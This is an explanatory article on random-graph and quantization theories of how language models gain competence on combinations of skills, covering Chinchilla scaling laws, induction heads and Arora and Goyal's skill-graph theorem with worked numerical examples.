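# Random-graph and quantization theories of how language models acquire combinations of skills

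## Smooth loss and new abilities: what the theories set out to explain

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As developers add parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), training text or computing power, the model's loss, or average prediction error, falls along a smooth and predictable curve. Individual abilities can improve much more abruptly. A small model may fail nearly every three-digit addition problem, while a larger one of the same design solves most of them. Two families of theory try to explain how the same process can produce both results. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and uses the mathematics of random graphs to work out what a lower loss implies about those skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and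 colleagues, 2023) supposes that networks learn knowledge in discrete units, called quanta, and that the smooth curve is the average of many small jumps.

### What the loss measures

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* gives the example "Fuel costs an arm and a", after which a good model puts most of its probability on "leg". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "leg", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the whole training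 text. Developers then measure the loss on text they held back from training.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because writers have choices. Let p(w) be the probability that a human writer continues with the word w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives to it. The expected loss is then a sum of two parts:

expected cross-entropy = Σ p(w) log(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The first sum is the entropy of language, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the excess entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of human writers.

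Suppose that half of all writers would continue a sentence with one word and half with another. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an expected loss of log 2, about 0.69. All of this loss is entropy, so the model has nothing left to learn. Now suppose the text is "317 + 225 =" and the answer is a single token. A competent writer is certain of 542. A model that splits its probability evenly between 542 and 532 also has a loss of 0.69, but all of it is excess entropy, because the model does not reliably carry the digit. The two cases cannot be distinguished by loss alone. Arora and Goyal point out that a body of text does not reveal how much of a model's loss is excess; finding out would require asking people how predictable each word was.

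### The Chinchilla formula

What researchers can do is estimate the split from a trend across many models. A scaling law is an empirical rule by which loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute. The best known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

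L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions. The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of text. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on limited data. Together the two penalties make up the excess entropy. (Arora and Goyal print the constant as 1.61. The slip does no harm, since their argument uses only the way the other two terms shrink.)

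Raising the training data of a Chinchilla-sized model from 100 billion tokens to one trillion divides the data term of its loss by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, taking it from 0.34 to 0.18. Total loss falls only 8%, from 2.12 to 1.95, because most of it is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can remove. The excess entropy, which is the loss above that floor, falls from 0.43 to 0.26. If the developers also make the network ten times larger, it falls to 0.22, about half its starting value. Arora and Goyal attribute a model's misunderstandings to this excess, which shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in scale, so a small drop in total loss can accompany a larger change in behaviour.

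The initial size of the excess is harder to estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure, refitted the formula, and obtained a constant of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. They traced the difference from the original fit to the rounding of the published exponents and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens, the original and the refit give similar total losses, 2.12 and 2.10, but different excesses, 0.43 and 0.28. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the formula's practical advice, about 20 training tokens per parameter, was fairly robust. The constant, which estimates the entropy, was less so, ranging from 1.57 to 1.90 when they added or subtracted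 a fixed amount from every parameter count. Any theory that converts excess entropy into a number of mistakes is therefore uncertain too. The rate of improvement is more certain, since under the refit a tenfold increase in both size and data divides the excess by a little over 2.2, which is close to the halving that Arora and Goyal assume.

### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the standard reference on emergence, calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family were tested on a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training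 compute, then rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

These thresholds are specific to the models of that time, and Wei and colleagues warn that better training data can bring out an ability at a smaller scale. Researchers also dispute how much of the abruptness comes from scores that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The definition does not require a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal hold that most abilities improve gradually as models grow, and prefer the term "slow emergence". Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for the formation of new and simpler internal representations, and regard most jumps on benchmarks as ordinary learning.

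Even a truly sudden gain in arithmetic may not visibly change the loss curve. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that the loss on these tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 0. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.000005, too little to see on a graph. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that individual abilities improve smoothly.

One change during training that is large enough to see involves induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is the second of two heads, in different layers, that form a circuit. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find where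 the current token last occurred, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If A B appeared earlier and A has just appeared again, the circuit makes B more likely, for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much language models gained from context by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The gain was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. This held for models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. After the transition, a model tested on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* was much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both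 earlier uses of "Mrs".

In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. This shows that the finished models rely on the heads, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it does not show that the formation of the circuit created the ability. A second experiment provides some of the missing evidence. Models with one layer normally never form induction heads or show the jump in this ability, but when Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could form them, the jump appeared. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

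More recent work supports the finding that induction heads form abruptly, but corrects the account of when they form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that the timing depends on how much text the model processes at each update. They detected no effect of model size in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. By their formula, a model that trains on 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time should form the heads after about 46 million tokens, while one that trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens should need about 820 million. A theory of discrete learning ought to explain both this sudden change during training and the arithmetic example, which compares finished models of different sizes.

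### Two accounts of many small skills

Arora and Goyal start from the scaling law and do not model the training process. They assume that understanding a piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a very large set, and that the model makes mistakes on fewer texts as excess entropy falls. Because each text involves a random set of skills, the remaining mistakes cannot be concentrated on a large share of the skills, whichever texts they occur in. The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess entropy, the competence their argument guarantees for single skills before the increase holds for pairs after it, and for sets of four after another tenfold increase. Quanta Magazine puts the number of four-skill combinations at about a trillion for 1,000 skills, but this counts every ordering separately. If order is ignored, there are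 about 41 billion. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion, far more than the 1.4 trillion tokens on which Chinchilla trained. A model that is competent on a good part of these must be handling combinations it never saw in training.

The second theory also relies on Zipf's law, the empirical observation that a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most common word therefore occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Many other ranked quantities follow similar power laws, some with a steeper or gentler decline.

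Michaud and colleagues propose that how often the skills behind prediction are useful follows a power law. They call each unit of knowledge or skill a quantum. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure for addition, and a network has either learned it fully or not at all. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the quantum of rank r helps with a share of predictions proportional to r^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A larger network has room for more quanta, and each new one lowers the loss on the predictions that depend on it. Later quanta help with fewer predictions, so each lowers the overall loss by less than the one before. After a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is the sum of the remaining drops, which is roughly proportional to n^−α and so also follows a power law.

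Both theories treat ability as made up of many separable skills, and neither requires the skills to be identified. Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law, which gives the rate at which loss falls, and derive competence from it. If future models departed from the Chinchilla curve, their theorem would still turn whatever loss remained into a guarantee of competence, but that guarantee would improve with scale at a different rate. Michaud and colleagues instead derive the power law, so a lasting departure from it would count against their account, or at least against the assumption that the frequencies with which skills are used follow a power law even for the rarest skills.

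The theories also differ over what it means to have a skill. Arora and Goyal measure competence in a skill as the share of test questions a model answers correctly on texts that require it, so competence is a matter of degree, and each text draws on several skills at once. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and in the simplest version each prediction depends on at most one quantum. Induction heads therefore matter more to Michaud and colleagues, who cite them as a structure that emerges in a discrete transition during training. Arora and Goyal's argument would still hold if every skill improved gradually.

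## The skill graph: what it means for a text to require skills

In 1971 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a sentence that became a classic test of language understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group. To choose the councilmen, readers use their knowledge that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence, neither of which the sentence states. Arora and Goyal use the example to show how a misunderstanding adds to a model's loss and why one short text requires several skills.

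To find out whether a model has understood the sentence, a tester can append the question "Who feared violence?" and offer the two groups as answers. Such a question, with a blank or a choice of answers, is called a cloze question. Human readers are certain of the answer, but language models of about 2016 were split roughly evenly between the two groups. As with the sum 317 + 225, an even split gives the model a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit, all of it excess entropy. Ambiguous pronouns are common in English, so a model that cannot resolve them should show excess entropy at many places in the surrounding text. Arora and Goyal infer that as excess entropy falls, such errors will tend to become less common.

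The pronoun is the obvious difficulty in the sentence, but a reader also has to recognize that "because" introduces a cause and know something about councilmen, permits and demonstrators. Another text with an ambiguous pronoun might be about a football transfer or a failed experiment, and would require different knowledge. Arora and Goyal treat the skills that a text requires as a random draw because of this variety.

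### The definitions

Arora and Goyal take test text from the same distribution as the training text and divide it into *text pieces* of equal length, between a paragraph and a few pages. Each piece has a weight that determines how much it counts in the average loss. A piece can also come with some of the preceding text, which the model may use but does not have to predict.

Arora and Goyal then assume a set of *skills*. Scholars have named thousands, and Arora and Goyal think trained models have learned many more that have no name. Quanta Magazine's examples include dividing two numbers, understanding the word "because" and detecting irony. The set can be enormous, as long as there are far more text pieces than skills.

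The *skill graph* is a network with two kinds of node, skills and text pieces. It is bipartite, meaning that every link joins a skill to a text piece. A link means that answering the cloze questions about that text requires the skill. Winograd's sentence would have links to pronoun resolution, causality, and the relevant facts about city politics.

Arora and Goyal define a *skill cluster* of degree k by an imaginary procedure that determines which skills each text is linked to. The procedure draws k skills independently at random, with common skills more likely to come up than rare ones. An unknown process turns these skills into a text that requires them, and another unknown process adds multiple-choice questions to test a reader's understanding of it. The same skill can come up twice, but with 10,000 equally common skills and k = 5, that happens in only about one text in a thousand.

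The questions appear only at test time, not in the training text, so the test differs slightly from training. A model only has to choose the right answer, not predict the questions' wording or position.

### Competence, and who pays for an error

A model's competence on a skill is one minus its error rate on questions about texts that require that skill. Each text is generated from k skills, made up of the one being measured and k − 1 others drawn at random. Competence on pronoun resolution, for example, is the model's success rate across all texts that involve an ambiguous pronoun, whatever other skills the texts require. For a combination of m skills, where m is at most k, those m are fixed and the remaining k − m are drawn at random.

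The formal definition sets the error rate equal to the expected prediction loss, with a value between 0 and 1, although logarithmic loss has no upper limit. The proofs avoid this problem by counting the texts a model fails, meaning those on which its total loss on the questions is at least 1/2. With one question and the loss in nats, a model fails if it gives the right answer a probability of about 61% or less. A model that gives each answer to Winograd's question a probability of 50% therefore fails, even though half its guesses would be right.

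One failed text counts against many skills. In *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, a lecture for a Princeton course, Chen and Arora (2024) suppose that Winograd's sentence requires five skills. The sentence then belongs to 31 tests, one for each combination of those skills: five single skills, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the full set of five. A model that misreads the sentence has an error in all 31 tests, even if its only weakness was not knowing what a permit is.

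Arora and Goyal describe this accounting as conservative because measured competence is a lower bound on the model's actual competence at a skill. Suppose a model applies each skill correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, and answers correctly only when it applies all five correctly. Its measured competence on every skill is then 0.98^5, or about 90%. Even a skill it never misapplied would score only about 92%, because of errors in the other four.

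In return, the theory doesn't need to identify which skill failed. *Skill-Mix* (2023), an evaluation that Arora and Goyal later designed with colleagues, points out that the theory also doesn't need to define what combining skills means. But the lower bound depends on the links being right. A model that had memorised Winograd's much-reprinted sentence would get credit for all five skills without using any of them.

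### Whether there is a fixed set of skills

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at Microsoft Research who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the theory's assumptions are "not crazy by any means". The most basic assumption is that a set of skills exists. Arora and Goyal observe that grammars, formal logic and theories of conversation each capture part of what language requires, and that unifying them may be impossible. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), who also use the skill graph, describe the skills behind English as latent and difficult to characterise in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*.

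Finding skills in real data is difficult, as one attempt shows. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, defined a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own body of text, where training on part of the text improves a model's predictions on the rest. They tested whether familiar ways of sorting data produce a useful set of skills. They drew a link from one group of texts to another if a model needed no more data to learn the second group when trained on both than when trained on the second alone.

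When Chen and colleagues sorted Alpaca, a collection of instructions, by type of instruction, 97.4% of the possible links between groups appeared. Almost every group helped every other, much as random groups would, and balancing the types in training lowered the loss by an average of only 0.007 compared with random sampling. When they sorted a collection of legal texts by source, only 3.9% of the links appeared, so the groups were almost unrelated. Sorting a third collection, Natural Instructions, by task category gave 42.7%. They also used an artificial reasoning puzzle whose skills they knew in advance. Sorting its examples by embeddings, the numerical representations that models give to texts, recovered the right skill at most 39% of the time. Sorting them by how the loss on each example changed during training raised this to 61%.

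These results show that the most obvious labels often fail to identify skills. They do not rule out a suitable set of skills, and Arora and Goyal reply that their theory only needs one to exist. But this means nobody can draw the graph for a real body of text and check it. It also leaves k undetermined. Arithmetic could count as one skill or as three (addition, carrying and place value), and the finer division gives a larger k. This choice matters because the theory's guarantees become stronger as k grows.

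### Random mixing and topics

In a short talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) singled out the random combination of skills as the important point of the framework. The Princeton lecture calls this the mixing assumption. It is meant to keep a model's errors from being concentrated in a few skills. Suppose that all skills are equally common, that each text requires five, and that a model is wholly incompetent at a tenth of the skills. The model must then fail every text that requires at least one of those skills, which is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, of texts. A model that fails only 10% of texts therefore cannot be wholly incompetent at a tenth of the skills.

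The obvious objection is that skills cluster by topic. A text that requires knowledge of enzymes is much more likely to require knowledge of chemical formulas than of sonnet metre. In an extreme case, a tenth of all skills might occur only in physics texts, which make up a tenth of the corpus and require no other skills. A model could then lack all of those skills and still fail only 10% of texts.

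If two skills are drawn independently, the share of texts that require both should equal the product of their separate shares. Chen and colleagues report that 5% of the data in Natural Instructions is in Spanish, 4% involves generating questions, and 0.2% involves generating questions in Spanish. The last figure is exactly the product of the other two. But Natural Instructions is a curated collection in which the same kinds of task recur in several languages, so the match is weak evidence about ordinary text. Enzymes and chemical formulas, for example, almost certainly appear together more often than independence would predict.

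Skills can also depend on one another because some contain others. Any text that requires long division also requires subtraction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, built 38 composite tasks out of simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In nine models from four families, the composite tasks mostly reached a fixed accuracy after their components. This finding is about the order of learning, which Arora and Goyal's independence assumption does not cover. But if a composite counts as a skill of its own, every text that requires it also requires its components, so the text's skills are not drawn independently. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, arrange skills in levels rather than in a single flat set, and each advanced skill has prerequisites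 on the level below.

Arora and Goyal handle the problem of topics by dividing the corpus into several skill clusters. A large cluster might hold everyday text, and smaller ones might hold text on finance, science or mathematical reasoning. Each text belongs to one cluster, but a skill can occur in several. The mixing assumption then has to hold only inside each cluster, where it is more plausible, and the theorem applies to each cluster separately.

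This repair leaves the theory unable to predict how quickly any one cluster improves, as Arora and Goyal acknowledge. The scaling law gives the loss for the whole corpus, which is a weighted average over the clusters, and many different patterns of improvement fit the same average. Suppose that everyday text makes up 90% of a corpus and mathematics 10%, that the excess entropy is 0.20 on both, and that scaling halves the overall figure to 0.10. The excess entropy may have halved on both, or it may have fallen to 0.089 on everyday text and stayed at 0.20 on mathematics. In the second case, the theory would not guarantee any new competence in mathematics. Predicting the rate for each cluster would take either an account of how training works or separate scaling laws for different kinds of text, and Arora and Goyal noted a lack of detailed studies of such laws.

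Liao and colleagues also allow several classes of skills and texts, and they do predict that the different classes of skills emerge together. Their prediction comes from an explicit model of the learning process, which Arora and Goyal deliberately leave out.

Smaller clusters only partly solve the problem. A mathematics cluster would still contain geometry and statistics, whose skills rarely appear in the same text. Dividing it further makes random mixing more realistic but increases the number of unknown rates, and each cluster must still contain far more texts than skills.

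### The same number of skills in every text

For simplicity, Arora and Goyal assume that every text requires exactly k skills. A random k would be natural, but they do not analyse it. Their discussion of the results implies that k varies, since they expect a college text to require more skills than a primary school text.

Later theorists have dropped the assumption that every text requires the same number of skills. Liao and colleagues let the number follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. With an average of five skills, about 4% of texts then require at most one skill and about 3% require ten or more. Nayak and Varshney use a binomial distribution, which is nearly the same when there are many skills. The variation matters in both models because the simplest kind of learner can only learn a new skill from a text in which nothing else is unfamiliar.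 If every text required exactly five skills, such a learner could never start. However, these theories differ from Arora and Goyal's and reach different conclusions, so they do not show that Arora and Goyal's theorem holds when k varies.

Clustering texts by the number of skills they require is a fairly easy way to rescue the theorem, because each cluster then meets the definition exactly. But the errors may be distributed unevenly among the clusters, so the rates are uncertain again. A model might improve quickly on texts that require few skills and slowly on those that require many, and the difference would not be visible in the overall loss.

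### Whether errors on the questions track excess entropy

So far the graph concerns errors on cloze questions, while the scaling law concerns the prediction of ordinary words. Arora and Goyal connect the two by assuming that a model's average loss on the cloze questions is within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess entropy on next-word prediction. They call this the cloze sufficiency assumption, and they need it to infer anything about the graph from a lower next-word loss.

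In their lecture, Chen and Arora illustrate the idea with a glass that falls off a table onto a marble floor. Humans continue with "shattered" with probability 7/8 and "bounced" with probability 1/8, while a model that does not understand glass swaps these probabilities. Its excess entropy is then ¾ log₂ 7, or 2.1 bits. They argue that errors of this size must be rare in a large model, because the average excess entropy falls below 0.1 once a model has more than a billion parameters and about 64 billion training tokens. That figure seems to be a mistake. At that size the Chinchilla formula gives an excess of 0.74 nats, or 1.1 bits, which is enough for a 2.1-bit error at half of all positions. Larger models do have less excess entropy, and so less room for such errors, but the average alone does not make serious misunderstandings rare.

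A deeper objection is that excess entropy need not come from misunderstanding. Suppose that human writers choose equally often between "big" and "large" in a sentence, and a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The model has an excess entropy of 0.02 nats even though it has misunderstood nothing. Conversely, a model could misread a pronoun without affecting its predictions, if the rest of the text never depends on who feared violence.

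Arora and Goyal support the assumption with a theorem. Take any position in a text, and let ε be the excess entropy there in nats. Put every word to which humans give a higher probability than the model does into list A, and all other words into list B. The cloze question is whether the next word is in A or in B. The difference between the human and the model probability of A is the total variation distance, the largest gap that any division of the vocabulary can produce. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this gap when the excess entropy is small. Arora and Goyal treat the gap as the model's chance of answering wrongly, and conclude that it is at most √(2ε). (The usual form of the inequality gives √(ε/2), which is half as large, so their bound is valid but loose.)

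If ε is 0.02, the chance of error is at most 20%. For Winograd's pronoun, the example that motivated the theorem, ε is 0.69 and the formula gives a bound of 1.18. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem gives no information in this case.

The theorem shows that a small excess means few errors on at least one question. But answering that question means sorting the entire vocabulary into two lists, which has no evident connection with pronouns, causes or any other skill. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the errors, whereas the assumption requires the errors and the excess to rise and fall together. This limit shrinks too slowly because it is proportional to the square root of the excess. When the excess halves, the limit falls by only 29%, while Arora and Goyal's conclusions about pairs and larger combinations need the errors to halve as well. The example of "big" and "large"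 shows that the square root is not just an artifact of the proof, since a model that moved from 60–40 to 55–45 would halve its gap but reduce its excess to a quarter.

The connection is much tighter where human readers are certain of the next word. If a model gives that word a probability q, its excess is −log q, and its chance of error, 1 − q, is at most that excess. This bound is close to what the theory needs, but it is unknown how much of a real model's excess lies at such positions.

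Evidence from real models is mixed. Arora and Goyal cite a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, who found that loss predicts performance on language tasks well regardless of a model's size, but they add that models with the same loss can differ somewhat on such tasks. Liu and colleagues, reviewing later work, write that overall loss does not directly correlate with task performance. Multiple-choice questions also test some skills poorly. Arora and Goyal concede that this is true of irony, a standard example of a skill, because one of the answers has to explain the joke.

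Their main defence is that the assumption does not concern any existing benchmark. The process that writes the questions is unknown, and they allow it to tailor the questions to the model under test. This makes the assumption easier to accept, because it requires only that a suitable set of questions exist for each model. But competence is then harder to interpret, because a small model and a large one may face different questions. Equal competence therefore need not mean equal performance on the same test, and a poor score on a published benchmark would not refute the assumption.

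## How lower loss implies competence on combinations of skills

Suppose every text requires k skills drawn at random, and a model's loss on the test questions is about as large as its excess entropy. A lower loss then means fewer failed texts, where a failed text is one with a loss of at least 1/2. If the average loss is δ, at most a share 2δ of all texts can be failures. Arora and Goyal call the share of failed texts θ and ask how much these failures can lower the model's competence on individual skills, and then on combinations of skills.

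Nobody knows which texts a model will fail on. The failures may not be a random sample, because a trained model has learned something about how skills and texts go together, and the unknown processes that produce the texts and questions may add other patterns. Arora and Goyal therefore prove a result that holds for every possible set of failed texts, including one chosen to make the model look incompetent at particular skills.

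### Counting the bad pairs

In a corpus of one million texts and 1,000 equally common skills, with k = 8 and θ = 0.05, the skill graph has eight million links, about 8,000 for each skill. The 50,000 failed texts account for 400,000 of these links.

Any 200 skills make up a fifth of the total, and this share is η, here 0.2. Each link has a one in five chance of leading to one of these skills, so a typical set of 50,000 texts has 80,000 links to them. That is 5% of the 1.6 million links that the 200 skills have altogether, the same as the overall failure rate. For all 200 skills to have an error rate above 17.5%, the failed texts would need more than 280,000 links to them, 3.5 times the typical number. The factor of 3.5 is β, and the 17.5% error rate is βθ.

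A set of failed texts and a set of skills form a bad pair if the texts have at least a certain number of links to the skills. Arora and Goyal show that the expected number of bad pairs in a random graph is close to zero. The probability that any bad pair exists cannot exceed this expected number, so a random graph very likely has none. Mathematicians call this kind of argument the probabilistic method.

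The number of possible sets of failed texts is enormous. From N texts one can choose θN in at most 2^(H(θ)N) ways, where H is the binary entropy:

H(θ) = θ log₂(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log₂(1/(1 − θ))

For a million texts and θ = 0.05, this is about 2^286,000. The same formula gives about 2^722 ways of choosing 200 skills from 1,000, a much smaller number because there are far fewer skills than texts.

Against this stands the tiny probability that any one pair is bad. At least 70% of the 400,000 links would have to lead to skills that each link reaches with a probability of only 20%. A standard bound puts the probability of this at no more than 2^(−kθN·D(βη‖η)), where D(x‖y) is the relative entropy of two proportions:

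D(x‖y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that defines excess entropy, measured here in bits and for two outcomes. D(0.7‖0.2) is 0.841, so the probability is at most about 2^−336,000. Multiplying this bound by the number of text sets and the number of skill sets gives an expected number of bad pairs below 2^−49,000. So in almost every graph of this kind, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 17.5%, whichever 50,000 texts the model fails.

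In a large enough corpus the number of skill sets stops mattering, and the condition for the guarantee becomes

H(θ) < kθ · D(βη‖η)

Arora and Goyal write the right-hand side in a longer but equivalent form. The left side measures how much freedom an opponent has in choosing the failed texts, and the right side measures how unlikely a given choice is to do the required damage. If the condition holds for some β > 1 with βη < 1, then at least a fraction 1 − η of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ.

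In the example, the smallest β that satisfies the condition is about 3.3, so at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most about 0.165. If the model fails 10% of texts instead of 5%, this limit rises to about 0.31.

### Why more skills per text give a stronger guarantee

An opponent who wants to damage the 200 chosen skills will fail the 50,000 texts that rely on them most. If every text required only one skill, all 50,000 could be texts about those 200 skills, which would then have an error rate of 25%. When every text requires eight skills, few texts draw mainly on the chosen 200. Even in the 50,000 texts the opponent picks, an average of only 4.2 of the eight links go to those skills, so their error rate is 13% and the rest of the damage falls on other skills.

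The table gives the highest error rate that the theorem allows on the best 80% of skills. Its last column gives the damage the opponent can actually do, found by adding up the worst texts directly. Arora and Goyal do not make this calculation.

| Skills per text (k) | Theorem, θ = 0.05 | Theorem, θ = 0.10 | Actual worst case, θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.225 |
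| 4 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.165 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Arora and Goyal predict from this pattern that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text, provided that the scaling law is the same for both. They say that this fits experts' intuition but know of no study of scaling laws for text of different quality. The condition is hard to meet, because keeping θ fixed while k doubles requires the model to be better at every skill to begin with. For example, a model that applies each skill correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, fails 15% of texts that require eight skills and 28% of texts that require sixteen.

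The guarantee also requires a very low loss. A θ of 0.05 follows from an average loss of 0.025 on the questions. By the Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla has an excess entropy of about 0.25 nats. If its loss on the questions is about the same, as the theory assumes, θ could be as high as 0.5. With k = 8 and η = 0.2, the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is then above 1, so it rules nothing out. If the excess halves with every tenfold increase in scale, a model would need more than three such increases over Chinchilla to reach the worked example. The refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a smaller excess, about 0.16, and a bound of about 0.8. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing models than for guaranteeing that any one model is competent.

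Real skills and texts also differ in how common they are. Arora and Goyal replace each skill with a number of copies proportional to its frequency, so that all the copies are equally common. For texts, the proof instead sorts them into classes of similar weight and shows that an opponent gains nothing by treating the classes differently. It does not copy texts, because the copies of a text would all link to the same skills and would no longer be random draws. The condition stays the same as long as no single text carries much weight.

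However, the theorem now weights each skill by how often it is used, so "80% of skills" means skills that account for 80% of all uses. If 10,000 skills follow Zipf's law, the most common 1,400 meet that threshold, so the guarantee could hold for them and fail for the other 8,600. Arora and Goyal expect common skills, and combinations of common skills, to reach a given level of competence sooner than rare ones.

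### From single skills to combinations

The simplest way to cover combinations is to treat each one as a single skill. A text that requires eight skills can count as a text that requires four pairs, so the theorem applies with 4 in place of 8. At θ = 0.05, at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of at most 0.21. But the same text contains only two separate sets of four skills, and the theorem gives no guarantee with 2 in place of 8. Arora and Goyal call this estimate weak and often trivial.

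Their better estimate comes from dividing the test texts at random into groups of m and combining each group into one longer piece that keeps all the original questions. With m = 2 and k = 8, each combined piece requires 16 skills, which make up eight pairs. The graph linking pieces to pairs therefore has eight links per piece, just as the original graph had eight links from each text to its skills, so the theorem applies again with k = 8.

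A joined piece counts as failed if the model gets any of its questions badly wrong, so joining texts in pairs roughly doubles the share of failures. Halving the model's loss offsets this increase, so pairs of skills then have the same guarantee that single skills had before. In general, a model with loss δ/m has the same guarantee for combinations of m skills as a model with loss δ has for single skills.

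If every tenfold increase in scale halves the excess entropy, each increase doubles the size of the combinations covered by the original model's guarantee for single skills. For k = 8, η = 0.2 and a starting model that fails 5% of texts, the next table gives the upper limit on the error rate for at least 80% of the combinations.

| Scale | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
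| Starting model | 0.165 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 10 times | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 100 times | 0.046 | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 times | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.088 | 0.165 |

The value 0.165 appears one column further to the right with each increase. Arora summarised this in his talk as "K doubles", and the abstract of a later ICLR talk, *Emergence of unexpected complex skills in LLMs* (2024), gives the same rule.

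Halving the excess entropy requires ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text. For Chinchilla, ten times as many parameters with the same text would lower it only from about 0.25 to 0.20. Since the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, each step in the table takes about a hundred times as much computing as the one before. Shorter accounts often omit that both must grow. Quanta Magazine describes an increase in either one as enough, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on teaching models one skill at a time, mentions only parameters.

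Joined pieces also differ from ordinary texts. One half might require irony and the other long division, and a model can handle both halves without using the two skills together, which is what Arora and Goyal's definition of competence on a combination requires. Forming the pairs only within each original text removes this problem whenever m divides k, although this is not stated in the proof.

### Slingshot generalization and combinations never seen

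Arora and Goyal consider the result surprising because there are too many combinations to learn one by one. They connect the result to the "poverty of the stimulus", Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little speech to learn a language from it alone and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar.

Suppose that there are 10,000 skills, and that a model trained on 10 billion tokens, roughly the amount used for models of GPT-2's generation, is competent at single skills. A thousandfold increase in scale brings the training text to 10 trillion tokens, and the theory then implies that the larger model is as competent at sets of eight skills as the smaller model is at single skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets. Even if every token began a new text with a different set of eight, the training text could contain at most about one in 250 trillion of them. A model that is competent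 on most sets of eight must therefore handle sets that were not in its training text.

(Arora and Goyal compare the 10^32 with 10^18 tokens, the amount of text after eight tenfold increases. By their own doubling rule three are enough, so the gap is even wider than they state.)

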